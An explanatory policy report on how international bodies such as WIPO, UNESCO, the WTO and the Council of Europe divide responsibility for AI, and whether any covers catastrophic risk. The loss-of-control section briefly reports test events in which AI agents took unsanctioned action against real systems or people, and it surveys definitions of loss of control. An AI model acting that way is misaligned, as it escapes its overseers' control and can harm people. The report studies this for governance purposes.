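# How international bodies divide responsibility for AI, and who covers catastrophic risk

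## Background: mandates, legal force and the meaning of catastrophic risk

No single international body is responsible for artificial intelligence (AI). States founded most of today's international organisations long before AI was a matter for diplomacy, and they gave each one a subject. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), for instance, covers patents and copyright, while UNESCO covers education, science and culture. As AI began to affect these subjects, each body took up the AI issues closest to its own work.

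That division suits a program with one use, such as reading X-rays, but is less suited to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. A single model can draft a patent claim, tutor a child and help plan a cyberattack. The most capable of these models are called frontier models. Some of the dangers that researchers and governments attribute to general-purpose models are catastrophic risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale, including human extinction. Whether any international body is responsible for preventing such harm depends on the tasks and powers that states have given it.

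### How a body becomes responsible for something

A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that states have given an international body by treaty or resolution. The founding treaty is the firmest source of a mandate. It sets out the organisation's purpose, organs and voting rules, which states can change only by formal amendment.

A resolution is quicker than a treaty because no parliament has to ratify it. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for two new institutions, a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. But the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both "within existing resources and mandates". Mandates of this kind accumulate, and the Assembly has become uneasy about this. It set up a group that same month to improve how states create, deliver and review mandates,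 according to IISD's *UNGA Establishes Informal Ad Hoc Working Group on UN80 Initiative* (2025).

International bodies also extend their own reach by treating a new technology as part of an existing task. They need no vote to do this, at least until a member state objects. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025) records that officials from across the UN, meeting in Vienna in October 2025, remarked on AI's growing relevance to their mandates in climate data, humanitarian coordination, intellectual property, space and the environment.

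An international body can act only within the field that states have assigned to it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to answer a question from the World Health Organization (WHO) about whether the use of nuclear weapons would be lawful. The judges reasoned that the WHO could deal with the health effects of such weapons, but that their legality lay outside its limited field. On the same reasoning, the WHO has a clear claim to deal with AI in hospitals and a much weaker claim to deal with how a company trains a frontier model, even if that model could help someone start an epidemic.

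Old mandates also lead governing bodies to focus on particular uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined nineteen countries and the European Union, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Four in five of the governing bodies it mapped have mandates older than general-purpose AI. Where duties exist, they fall mostly on the firms and platforms that these bodies already supervised, and seldom on the model's developer. This working paper covers domestic institutions, so it is only indirect evidence about international ones, but old mandates could well have the same effect there.

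### The kinds of body, and what each does about AI

A specialised agency is an organisation with its own treaty, members and budget that is linked to the UN by agreement. Examples are WIPO, UNESCO, the WHO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Labour Organization (ILO). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is similar but has a separate legal relationship with the UN and reports to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Assembly and the Council are organs of the UN itself and act under its Charter.

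A treaty conference is a periodic meeting of the states that have joined a treaty, held to review it or add to it. States discuss autonomous weapons at such meetings under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Council of Europe are outside the UN. The OECD consists mainly of rich market economies, and the Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union.

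| Body (year of founding treaty) | Founding task | Main AI activity |
|---|---|---|
| WIPO (1967) | Promote the protection of intellectual property | Talks among states on AI, patents and copyright |
| UNESCO (1945) | Cooperation in education, science and culture | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) |
| CCW (1980) | Ban or restrict weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately | Expert group on autonomous weapons |
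| ITU (1865) | Coordinate telecommunications | Technical standards for AI |
| WHO (1946) | Protect and promote health | Guidance on AI in health |
| ILO (1919) | Set labour standards | Research on AI and jobs |
| IAEA (1956) | Promote peaceful nuclear energy and verify that states do not divert it to weapons | Uses of AI in nuclear science and technology |
| OECD (1960) | Coordinate economic policy | AI Principles (2019), monitoring of AI incidents |
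| Council of Europe (1949) | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Framework Convention on AI (2024) |

Several of these activities overlap. ITU's *AI for Good Member States Briefing* (2026) lists an initiative on AI for health with the WHO and WIPO, and an exchange of AI standards that ITU runs with ISO and IEC, two standards organisations outside the UN. The ILO's labour standards already apply to digital work, whether or not they were written for AI. The OECD also hosts the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments. Ministers from Singapore and South Korea co-chaired its council meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, and their summary (GPAI, 2026) described the group's mission as championing "human-centric" AI that promotes growth and well-being.

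### Binding texts, and the rules for adopting them

A treaty in force binds the states that have ratified it. A non-binding instrument, such as a recommendation or declaration, is a text that states adopt without a legal duty to obey it. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which 193 member states adopted in November 2021, is one example. Such texts can still matter. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) gives "significant weight" to anything member states have negotiated and approved, because it expresses their commitments, but acknowledges that terms and legal effects vary between organisations.

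A treaty designed to be legally binding can take a long time to impose actual duties, as the Council of Europe's convention on AI shows. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian press analysis, it needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, at least four more parties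 must ratify, including at least three member states.

Under the law of treaties, signatories must refrain from acts that would defeat the convention's object and purpose, even before it enters into force. But the conference of parties that would interpret the convention and oversee its application cannot begin work until then. Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this condition "expressive hard law". The convention has the form of a treaty, but for now it is mostly a signal that improves governments' reputations without immediately changing their own rules.

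Once in force, the convention will require each party to address the risks from private actors, including the companies that build most frontier models, but will let it decide how. The EU has declared that it will do so through its AI Act. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

The preference for softer texts also appears within states. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI.

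International bodies also differ in how they make decisions. At UNESCO, a simple majority of the General Conference can adopt a recommendation, and a two-thirds majority can adopt a convention, which binds only the states that ratify it. The UN General Assembly also adopts resolutions by vote, but most are only recommendations. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a substantive decision.

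The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no participating state objects. According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on arms and conflict, the group has agreed after more than ten years of talks on the core principles that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons systems. There is a reasonable case for consensus in arms control, because a rule that the main military powers reject may change little on the battlefield, and states are more likely to keep a promise they made willingly. The drawback is that one government can block a decision that all the others support.

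States sometimes get around an objector by taking a proposal to another forum. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at its final negotiating conference. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3 but could not make the objectors join.

### Coordination without command

The UN has tried to coordinate the many bodies working on AI, mainly through its Chief Executives Board for Coordination, a 31-member forum of the heads of UN organisations, chaired by the Secretary-General. In October 2020 the Board's programme committee created an Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, led jointly by ITU and UNESCO. According to the Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*, the group's tasks were to exchange information, strengthen the UN's own capacity, complement existing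 efforts and help agencies cooperate when they train or advise member states.

The group had no power to give orders. It wrote ten principles for the UN's own use of AI, prepared the 2024 white paper from a survey of UN entities, and built an online hub that lists more than 700 AI initiatives. It could point out that two agencies were doing the same work but could not make either of them stop, because each agency answers to its own member states through its own governing body. Some governments want to keep this arrangement. In a discussion that the United Nations (2025) summarised, one delegation supported stronger coordination but insisted that system-wide approaches should not be imposed on an organisation without its governing body's consent.

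In October 2025, the programme committee ended the working group's mandate, reasoning that the committee's subsidiary groups were temporary and served internal coordination. Only weeks earlier, the General Assembly had named the group among the resources that should support the new panel and dialogue. ITU and UNESCO proposed to continue it as a stand-alone mechanism, and committee members strongly supported the idea. ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* now describes the group as "a stable institutional coordination mechanism" of more than 50 UN entities, with ITU and UNESCO as its joint secretariat. The change makes the group more permanent but does not give it authority over its members.

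### What counts as catastrophic risk

Discussions of catastrophic risk from AI mostly concern deliberate misuse, loss of control, and military decisions that escalate.

Deliberate misuse means that a person, group or state uses AI to cause harm. The case officials discuss most is CBRN uplift, meaning help from AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to develop or use. AI might help a novice troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, while for a trained scientist it might mainly save time. Deliberate misuse also includes cyberattacks on power or water systems. Schwab and colleagues point out that developers establish such capabilities when they train a model, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them. A body that looks only at AI in medicine, or only at AI in schools, therefore has difficulty noticing them.

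Loss of control occurs when people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. Early, much milder examples of related behaviour have appeared in testing. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. These events are evidence that agents can exceed their limits, but they do not establish that people would be unable to stop them.

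Military escalation can happen even when every system works as designed. If commanders rely on AI to read warning signals or choose targets, they may have less time to question the results, and an opponent with similar tools may respond just as fast. A similar danger arose without AI in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Faster systems could leave people less time to make such judgments. However, it is uncertain how much AI would raise the danger of war, and better information might sometimes calm a crisis.

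Portfolio reports that some experts consider talk of extinction exaggerated and fear that it hides existing problems, such as discriminatory algorithms, deepfakes and market concentration. Someone can hold this view and still want rules against CBRN uplift, so the disagreement is partly about probability and partly about what deserves scarce political attention.

The legal definitions differ too. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets a numerical threshold for catastrophic risk that is far below extinction: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident of certain listed kinds. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and co-authors that found no direct counterpart in EU law. The EU's term is "systemic risk". Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* gives as examples CBRN incidents,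 cyber offences, loss of human control and violations of fundamental rights. Rights violations can be grave without being catastrophic under California's definition, so a government could report that it regulates "systemic risk" and mean something much wider than mass casualties.

Loss of control is even harder to define. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared definitions from governments, expert groups and think tanks and found no consensus. Some definitions require an AI more intelligent than humans, while others require only a sufficiently capable one. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of experts, defines loss of control as having no clear path to regaining it, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does not necessarily treat it as irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal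 has the broadest definition, which includes a system that departs from rules set by its operators. Read literally, that could cover a fairly ordinary malfunction.

Stix and colleagues propose sorting cases of loss of control by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" is harmful but relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and may be very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. They based the scheme on twelve scenarios from the literature, using economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, and they warn that the boundaries are not exact. They leave out human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer direct their own future, because they consider it too uncertain.

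The degree of loss of control affects which bodies would be responsible. A health or telecommunications body could handle a deviation in a hospital or a telephone network, while several bodies would probably share the response to a bounded event. Nobody would be left to respond after a strict loss of control, so an institution meant to deal with that possibility would need a say beforehand in how companies develop and deploy the models.

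## Intellectual property: what WIPO can and cannot decide about AI

Intellectual property (IP) law helps determine who may copy, use or inspect an AI model. Developers rely on trade secrecy to keep their methods from competitors, but outside evaluators may need some of that information to check a model for dangerous capabilities. Patents make technical methods public, including potentially harmful ones. WIPO is the UN agency for IP, so its work could affect catastrophic risk even though its mandate does not mention safety.

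### What the founding convention allows

WIPO grew out of the Paris Convention of 1883, which covers patents and trademarks, and the Berne Convention of 1886, which covers copyright. According to WIPO's *Summary of the Convention Establishing the World Intellectual Property Organization*, the secretariats of the two treaties united in 1893. WIPO replaced the joint secretariat in 1970 and became a specialised agency of the UN in 1974.

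Under its founding convention, signed in Stockholm in 1967, WIPO's two objectives are to promote the protection of IP throughout the world and to ensure administrative cooperation among the "Unions", the groups of states that have joined treaties such as the Paris and Berne conventions. The founding convention defines IP broadly, to include rights relating to inventions in every field, scientific discoveries, literary works and protection against unfair competition, as well as all other rights that result from intellectual activity. Rights over a model's code, training data or output could all fall within this definition.

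WIPO's powers are much narrower. It encourages states to harmonise their laws and conclude treaties, advises governments that ask for help, publishes studies and runs registration services. Under Article 4, it must also "take all other appropriate action", but only to attain the two objectives. The convention does not let WIPO inspect a company or order it to change a product. The Conference, in which each member state has one vote, can adopt recommendations on IP by two-thirds of the votes cast.

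WIPO may also agree to administer a treaty concluded elsewhere, if its General Assembly approves by three-quarters of the votes cast. But the treaty must be "designed to promote the protection of intellectual property", so an agreement on testing frontier models would be unlikely to qualify.

WIPO's members have limited IP rights despite this emphasis on protection. Their 2013 Marrakesh Treaty requires its parties to let certain organisations make accessible copies of books for blind and visually impaired people without the copyright owner's permission. WIPO's members could plausibly negotiate an exception for safety research too, provided it concerned IP rights and not the safety of models in general.

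### From the Conversation to the Global Forum

WIPO began a series of public meetings on IP and AI in 2019, which it later widened into the Conversation on IP and Frontier Technologies. According to WIPO's *Global Forum on IP and AI*, the series drew nearly 20,000 participants. Its successor for AI is a yearly Global Forum, which WIPO says has no norm-setting function. Member states would still negotiate any rules in the standing committees, where they discuss patents, copyright and other subjects separately.

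The first Forum met in Geneva on 9 and 10 November 2026. Wang (2026) reports in *首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛聚焦治理新挑战* that the Director General, Daren Tang, asked what the IP system should protect in the age of AI, how it could adapt faster, and how creators, developers and the public could arrive at workable licences and payment. The discussions covered authorship, AI training, the protection of human characteristics such as voice, and IP management.

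Some governments want binding rules. At the Forum, the head of Azerbaijan's IP agency proposed an international protocol on the legal status of AI-generated content, along with 25 to 30 years of special protection for works AI produces autonomously, according to Trend's *Всемирная организация интеллектуальной собственности высоко оценила предложения Азербайджана*. The Forum had no power to open negotiations on the proposal.

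The committees have moved slowly. WIPO's *Report on the Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR)* (2026) places generative AI within "Copyright in the Digital Environment", a topic the copyright committee has discussed under "Other Matters" since 2015. In December 2025 the committee requested a study of how states regulate the use of copyright works in AI training, including permission, enforcement and compensation. Members recorded that the request did not commit them to a work plan proposed by Latin American and Caribbean states. Indonesia has proposed a legally binding instrument on digital copyright royalties, which is also still under discussion.

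At the committee's next session, in May 2026, the law professor Daniel Gervais described the planned scope of the study. WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2026) scheduled a substantial discussion of the study for the session of 30 November to 4 December 2026. In July, the assemblies took note of the committee's report and told the committee to continue work on all ongoing issues, according to *WIPO General Assembly Provides More Insight Into Way Forward on L&Es*. That decision kept AI on the agenda but neither set a rule nor instructed the committee to draft one.

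### Inventors, authors, training data and disclosure

WIPO's patent committee has considered whether an AI system can be an inventor, but national offices and courts have decided the question. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler filed patent applications that named his system DABUS as the inventor. WIPO published one through its international filing system, which forwards applications to national and regional offices but does not grant patents. South Africa, which did not examine the substance of applications, granted a patent in 2021. The UK Supreme Court held in 2023 that an inventor must be a natural person.

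Courts have also divided over authorship, partly because the Berne Convention does not define "author". In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an image that a user had made with an AI system, because his choice of prompts and settings reflected his own intellectual effort. In 2025 a US appeals court held that a work needs a human author, in a case where Thaler had named a machine as the sole author. The facts of the two cases differed, and both rulings tied copyright to a human contribution, but courts can still disagree about how much contribution is enough.

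Training AI on copyright works involves larger sums, and it too has remained a national matter. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory blanket licence that would let developers train on any lawfully accessed work if they paid through a central body. Hindustan Times' *Government panel to study AI-copyright hasn't met since June* (2026) reports that the proposal has no final version. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court provisionally held that OpenAI's training on a news agency's content was fair dealing, and the agency appealed. In a pre-publication report of May 2025, the US Copyright Office considered fair use highly dependent on the facts and weaker where a model's output competes with the works it learned from, according to Mondaq's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-opens The Door On The Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026). PR Newswire's *Copyright in China 2026 Exhibition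 Opens in Geneva* (2026) reports that an official of China's copyright administration said there that the country is drafting copyright rules for AI.

The fourth question is what an applicant must disclose in return for a patent. In a 2020 issues paper, WIPO asked how an inventor could adequately describe an algorithm that changes as it learns. It raised the possibility of a deposit system for algorithms, modelled on the existing one for microorganisms, in which inventors deposit a sample because a written description may not be enough. Such a system would give an outside institution custody of some AI technology, though its purpose would be to explain inventions rather than to test safety. WIPO's members have not adopted it.

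WIPO's members have written a binding disclosure rule for genetic resources. In 2024 they concluded two treaties, one on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge and the other on design law (WIPO, 2026). The first requires patent applicants to disclose the origin of genetic resources on which their inventions are based, but it needs fifteen ratifications to enter into force. WIPO can therefore still produce rules about what companies must reveal, but so far none of them concern AI.

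### The WTO's share

The main enforceable international rules on IP are in the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which took effect in 1995 as part of the WTO's founding. TRIPS sets minimum standards for patents, copyright, trade secrets and other rights, and it incorporates most of the Paris and Berne conventions. WIPO still administers those conventions and gives technical assistance, while the WTO's TRIPS Council monitors how members apply TRIPS. The two organisations signed a cooperation agreement in 1995.

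TRIPS has much stronger enforcement than the Paris and Berne conventions. The conventions allow states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but no state has ever done so. Under TRIPS, a government can bring a complaint to a WTO panel and, if it wins and the other side does not comply, can ask for permission to retaliate, for instance with tariffs. Companies and safety institutes cannot bring cases. The procedure has weakened since December 2019, when the WTO's Appellate Body was left with too few judges to hear new appeals. A losing government can now stall a ruling by appealing it, unless the parties have agreed on another route, such as the interim arbitration arrangement that the EU, China and others use.

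TRIPS does not mention AI. Its members have formally amended it only once, to help countries without drug factories import cheaper medicines, and that amendment was adopted in 2005 but took effect in 2017. The answers to new AI questions will therefore depend for some time on how governments and panels interpret provisions from 1994.

### An evaluator asks for a trade secret

Suppose an independent evaluator wants to know whether a frontier model would make it easier for someone to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evaluator asks the developer for the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), a version without the usual safeguards, and records of the training data. The developer replies that these are trade secrets.

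Article 39 of TRIPS protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been kept secret through reasonable steps. Model weights and training methods could well meet these conditions. States must enable the holder to prevent others from acquiring, using or disclosing such information in ways "contrary to honest commercial practices", such as breach of contract or breach of confidence. TRIPS gives evaluators no right of access, so a developer can refuse them unless a national law or a contract requires access. A developer can also show evaluators the material under a confidentiality agreement without necessarily losing protection, because it is still taking reasonable steps to keep the material secret.

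The case changes if a government requires developers by law to admit accredited evaluators. Article 39 is aimed at dishonest commercial conduct, so it does not obviously apply to an evaluator who acts under such a law and keeps the information confidential. The article has a stricter rule for test data that companies must submit to get drugs or farm chemicals approved. Governments must protect these data against unfair commercial use and may disclose them only where necessary to protect the public or where the data remain protected against such use. That rule does not extend to AI models, but it shows that the drafters expected regulators to demand valuable secrets from companies and keep them confidential.

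A law that made the weights public would be harder to defend. Publication would destroy the secret and let users remove the safeguards. The government might invoke Article 8, which allows measures necessary to protect public health or to promote the public interest in sectors of vital importance. But these measures must be consistent with the rest of TRIPS, so the article works better as a guide to interpretation than as an exemption. A WTO panel used it that way in 2018, when it upheld Australia's restrictions on trademarks on cigarette packs.

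The security exception in Article 73 is stronger but does not fit routine inspection well. It covers action that a state considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another emergency in international relations. In 2020 a panel applied it to a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia over pirated broadcasts. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break in relations with Qatar was such an emergency, but found no plausible link between Saudi Arabia's security and its failure to prosecute the pirate broadcaster. A yearly inspection programme in peacetime could have trouble meeting this test. Article 73 also allows a state to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and a government could more easily use that provision to exclude a foreign evaluator than to secure access for one.

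Other trade agreements may matter more than TRIPS. The agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada prohibits each government from demanding source code, or algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling software from the other countries. It makes an exception for a regulator's specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. An evaluator working for a regulator might fall within this exception, but a general duty to submit every model before release could be harder to reconcile with the agreement. In the EU, the AI Act already allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts and request access, including to source code, though the authorities must keep trade secrets confidential. Legislators can therefore largely overcome the practical obstacle of trade secrecy if they are willing to.

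WIPO has no power to decide the dispute. It could advise a government on drafting the access law, and its arbitration centre could hear a contractual dispute between the two sides if both agreed. The centre's rules let a tribunal appoint a confidentiality adviser, who can examine secret material and report on it without revealing it to the other party. This is a useful precedent for model evaluation, but only where the developer has already consented to arbitration.

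WIPO's treaties could affect evaluators in another way, because the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996 requires its parties to provide legal remedies against people who bypass technical locks on copyright works. In the United States, researchers asked for an exemption from the corresponding law so that they could test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in 2024, reasoning that the main obstacle was companies' control of their platforms, such as account suspensions, rather than the law on technical locks. At WIPO, the United States has proposed a study of business models based on such locks. The copyright committee could also discuss how the locks affect safety research, which would be clearly within its subject.

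### Dangerous patents and open models

Patent law can make dangerous methods public. The TRIPS agreement requires applicants to describe an invention clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out, and most patent offices publish applications after eighteen months. An application might describe how to make a pathogen more harmful or remove a model's safeguards. Article 27 allows states to refuse a patent when preventing the invention's commercial use is necessary to protect public order or human life. But a refusal does not ban the method, and it may come after the application has been published.

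Keeping a patent secret is therefore more relevant than refusing it, and that power belongs to states. In 1936 the physicist Leo Szilard assigned his British patent on the nuclear chain reaction to the Admiralty to keep it secret, and the patent office published it only in 1949. US law still allows secrecy orders where publication might harm national security, and several thousand are in force. The Patent Cooperation Treaty, which governs WIPO's international filing system, leaves each state free to take such measures. WIPO may itself omit passages that it considers contrary to morality or public order, but it must supply copies of them on request, so this power is nearly useless against dangerous information. Patent secrecy also does not stop a researcher from publishing a method in a paper without applying for a patent.

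Some developers publish a model's weights under licences that forbid uses such as weapons development. Others use permissive terms, as DeepSeek did when it released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025. A restrictive licence gives the developer grounds to sue a company that breaks the terms, which may deter firms with assets and a reputation to protect. It is unlikely to deter a terrorist group, and no licence can recall copies already downloaded. It is uncertain whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training process generates them automatically, although a contract may bind users who accepted it. Neither WIPO nor TRIPS prescribes safety terms for these licences.

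### Whether WIPO should do more

Some governments want WIPO to concentrate on its existing work. At the July 2026 assemblies, Germany spoke for Group B, a group of industrialised countries. It said that promoting IP protection was WIPO's core mandate and that improving the filing and registration systems should remain the first priority (WIPO, *General Statements*). Fees from users of these systems supply around 95 percent of WIPO's income. Group B supported talks on AI in the patent and copyright committees but did not address catastrophic risk.

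The case for WIPO staying out of AI risk is fairly convincing. Its expertise is in IP law and registration, and it has no laboratory for testing models. If it took up model safety, governments could trade safety rules for concessions on royalties or patents, and a developer might prefer WIPO to a stricter regulator. UNESCO already treats culture and data as ethical questions, so more broad principles from WIPO would probably add little.

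Restraint has a drawback, however, if WIPO promotes stronger trade secrecy without considering who may need to inspect the secrets. The organisation advises governments on legislation, and a model law without an exception for safety testing could make inspection harder in every country that copied it. WIPO could study such exceptions, and its members could negotiate them, without a new mandate. Others would still decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release.

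### Voting rules and actual practice

WIPO's founding convention establishes its legal powers but is a poor guide to how often it uses them. In practice members look for consensus, although the voting rules provide for decisions by a two-thirds majority. In July, Group B asked the Director General to stress the importance of consensus, particularly in negotiating rules. The copyright committee has discussed updated protection for broadcasters since 1998 and has not yet agreed to call a final treaty conference. A treaty on AI and copyright could take as long, even if most governments wanted one.

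WIPO can also gain influence without adopting any rule. In March 2026 it launched the AI Infrastructure Interchange, where experts discuss technical tools such as watermarks and systems for identifying works. WAM's *WIPO launches AI Infrastructure Interchange* (2026) reports that more than 90 experts, including some from AI developers, will first map existing copyright infrastructure. The project will not set policy or legal standards, according to the International Publishers Association's *SCCR 47 day 4 racing through the agenda*. But *From AI Policy to AI Infrastructure*, an outside analysis, notes that the Interchange and WIPO's work on AI tools for trademark examiners began before member states met at the Forum to discuss the overall direction. Technical choices could therefore narrow the remaining policy choices, though it is too early to know whether they will.

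The public record gives only a partial account of the negotiations. The chair's summary of the May session, which the committee did not have to approve, describes the informal talks on broadcasting and copyright exceptions as "constructive" without attributing positions to governments. *WIPO General Assembly 2026* (2026), by the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), complains that WIPO increasingly conducts important negotiations on rules in secret. KEI is an advocate, but negotiating in secret does make it hard to find out which governments slowed a proposal, and why.

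## Ethics: what UNESCO's Recommendation asks of states

UNESCO has a much broader mandate than WIPO. Its constitutional purpose is to contribute to peace through education, science and culture, and few of AI's effects on people fall entirely outside those subjects. Its member states used this breadth in the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which covers safety, human oversight and life-and-death decisions. But most of the Recommendation's provisions concern discrimination, privacy, inequality and the environment, so readers have to infer much of how it applies to catastrophic risk from general language.

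### How experts and governments wrote the text

UNESCO's General Conference, the meeting of all its members, commissioned the Recommendation in November 2019. In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from every region, who worked online because of the pandemic and finished a first version by May. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes the consultation that summer, which included an online survey with more than 800 responses and produced over 50,000 comments. The experts then revised their text and sent it to governments.

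According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), 102 member states negotiated the Recommendation in two online sessions in April and June 2021. The first session covered so little of the text that the Kuwaiti chair arranged twelve days of informal talks before the second. Delegates worked through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. UNESCO later recounted that the General Conference adopted the result in November by acclamation, without a formal vote. The United States, which has the most leading AI developers, had left UNESCO in 2018 and only observed the negotiations, so it was not among the 193 states that adopted the text.

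Some amendments softened the text. Russia wanted to add that states would apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought this was obvious in a non-binding instrument but accepted it. Delegates later cited the concession as a reason not to weaken the passage on business as well. Russia also objected that evaluating policies was not UNESCO's job. Many governments disagreed and kept the evaluation tools, although by then they had agreed to offer them only to "interested" member states.

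The rapporteur's report is good evidence of what governments argued about, but it is selective. It names countries mostly when they asked for their concerns to appear, which helps explain why Russia and Iran come up so often. Governments that were satisfied with the text appear much less often.

### Values, principles and policy areas

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) starts with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. It turns these into standards of conduct through ten principles: proportionality, safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency, accountability, public awareness, and governance that adapts and involves many groups. It then sets out what governments should do in eleven policy areas: impact assessment,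 governance, data, international development, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy, and health.

The principle of human oversight follows from the value of human dignity and means that people or legal entities must always bear responsibility for what an AI system does. The Recommendation applies this principle in its policy area on governance, where it advises states not to give AI systems legal personality, which would let a company blame the system itself. Japan asked the meeting to leave that question open because there was no international consensus, but a strong majority kept the advice.

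Principles can also conflict. Under the Recommendation, transparency may require a developer to share code or datasets where there are serious threats to human rights. In their first version, the experts had taken nearly the opposite view, that transparency does not usually include sharing them. Singapore warned that requiring disclosure so broadly, without specifying who should receive the material, might infringe privacy and intellectual property and compromise cybersecurity. The Recommendation leaves such conflicts to a "contextual assessment" that considers proportionality and human rights. An evaluator seeking a developer's trade secrets could cite the passage on sharing code but could not enforce it.

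The Recommendation applies to the whole life cycle of an AI system, from research and design through deployment and use to disassembly and termination, including trade and financing. This matters for general-purpose AI because a rule about use alone would not apply until someone used the model, for example in a school or hospital. Under the life-cycle approach, ethical duties begin earlier and cover the researchers who train the model and arguably the investors who fund it.

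### Readiness assessments, impact assessments and state reports

UNESCO has developed two main tools to help governments apply the Recommendation, the readiness assessment and the ethical impact assessment. According to UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology*, both tools are meant to assess and improve how well a country's laws, policies and institutions can cope with AI, and how closely AI systems follow the Recommendation's values and principles.

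A readiness assessment begins when a government agrees to take part. A national team and UNESCO then gather information about the country's legal, social, economic, scientific and technical situation, and publish a report with proposals. By 2025 UNESCO counted roughly 70 participating countries, including some that had only begun. Chile completed the first assessment in 2023. The following year its government updated the national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. The assessment may well have helped, but it was not the only cause, since Chile had already adopted its first AI policy in 2021.

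The country reports typically find outdated data protection laws, uneven internet access, a shortage of trained officials and too few women in technical jobs. These problems make AI harder to govern, but a country could fix all of them and still have nobody able to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

The ethical impact assessment is closer to a safety procedure. UNESCO published its version in 2023, mainly for public bodies that buy AI systems. The team responsible first considers whether the task needs AI, then goes through each principle to identify who could be harmed and how to prevent that harm. The Recommendation also asks governments to provide for external review, and developers to test systems that may threaten human rights before putting them on the market.

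This works reasonably well for a ministry that wants a chatbot to handle benefit claims. The ministry can find out which claimants the system is likely to treat unfairly and decide not to buy it. It is much less likely to discover that the underlying model could help someone produce a nerve agent. The developer is better placed to test for that, and needs to do so before selling to any ministry.

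The third instrument is reporting. UNESCO's constitution obliges members to submit each recommendation to their competent authorities, normally within a year, and to report on what they have done about it. A government can therefore ignore the advice, but it is supposed to report that it has. UNESCO usually collects these reports every four years through a questionnaire in which governments describe their own actions. The answers can show how many countries have passed a law or appointed an ethics committee, but they are weak evidence of whether any AI system became safer as a result. UNESCO has no penalty for a late or flattering report.

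### Looking for catastrophic risk in the text

The Recommendation does not mention extinction, catastrophe, loss of control or general-purpose AI. The word "existential" appears once, in a passage about humanity's dependence on ecosystems. One reason for these omissions is that the General Conference adopted the text a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few diplomats had used a general-purpose model.

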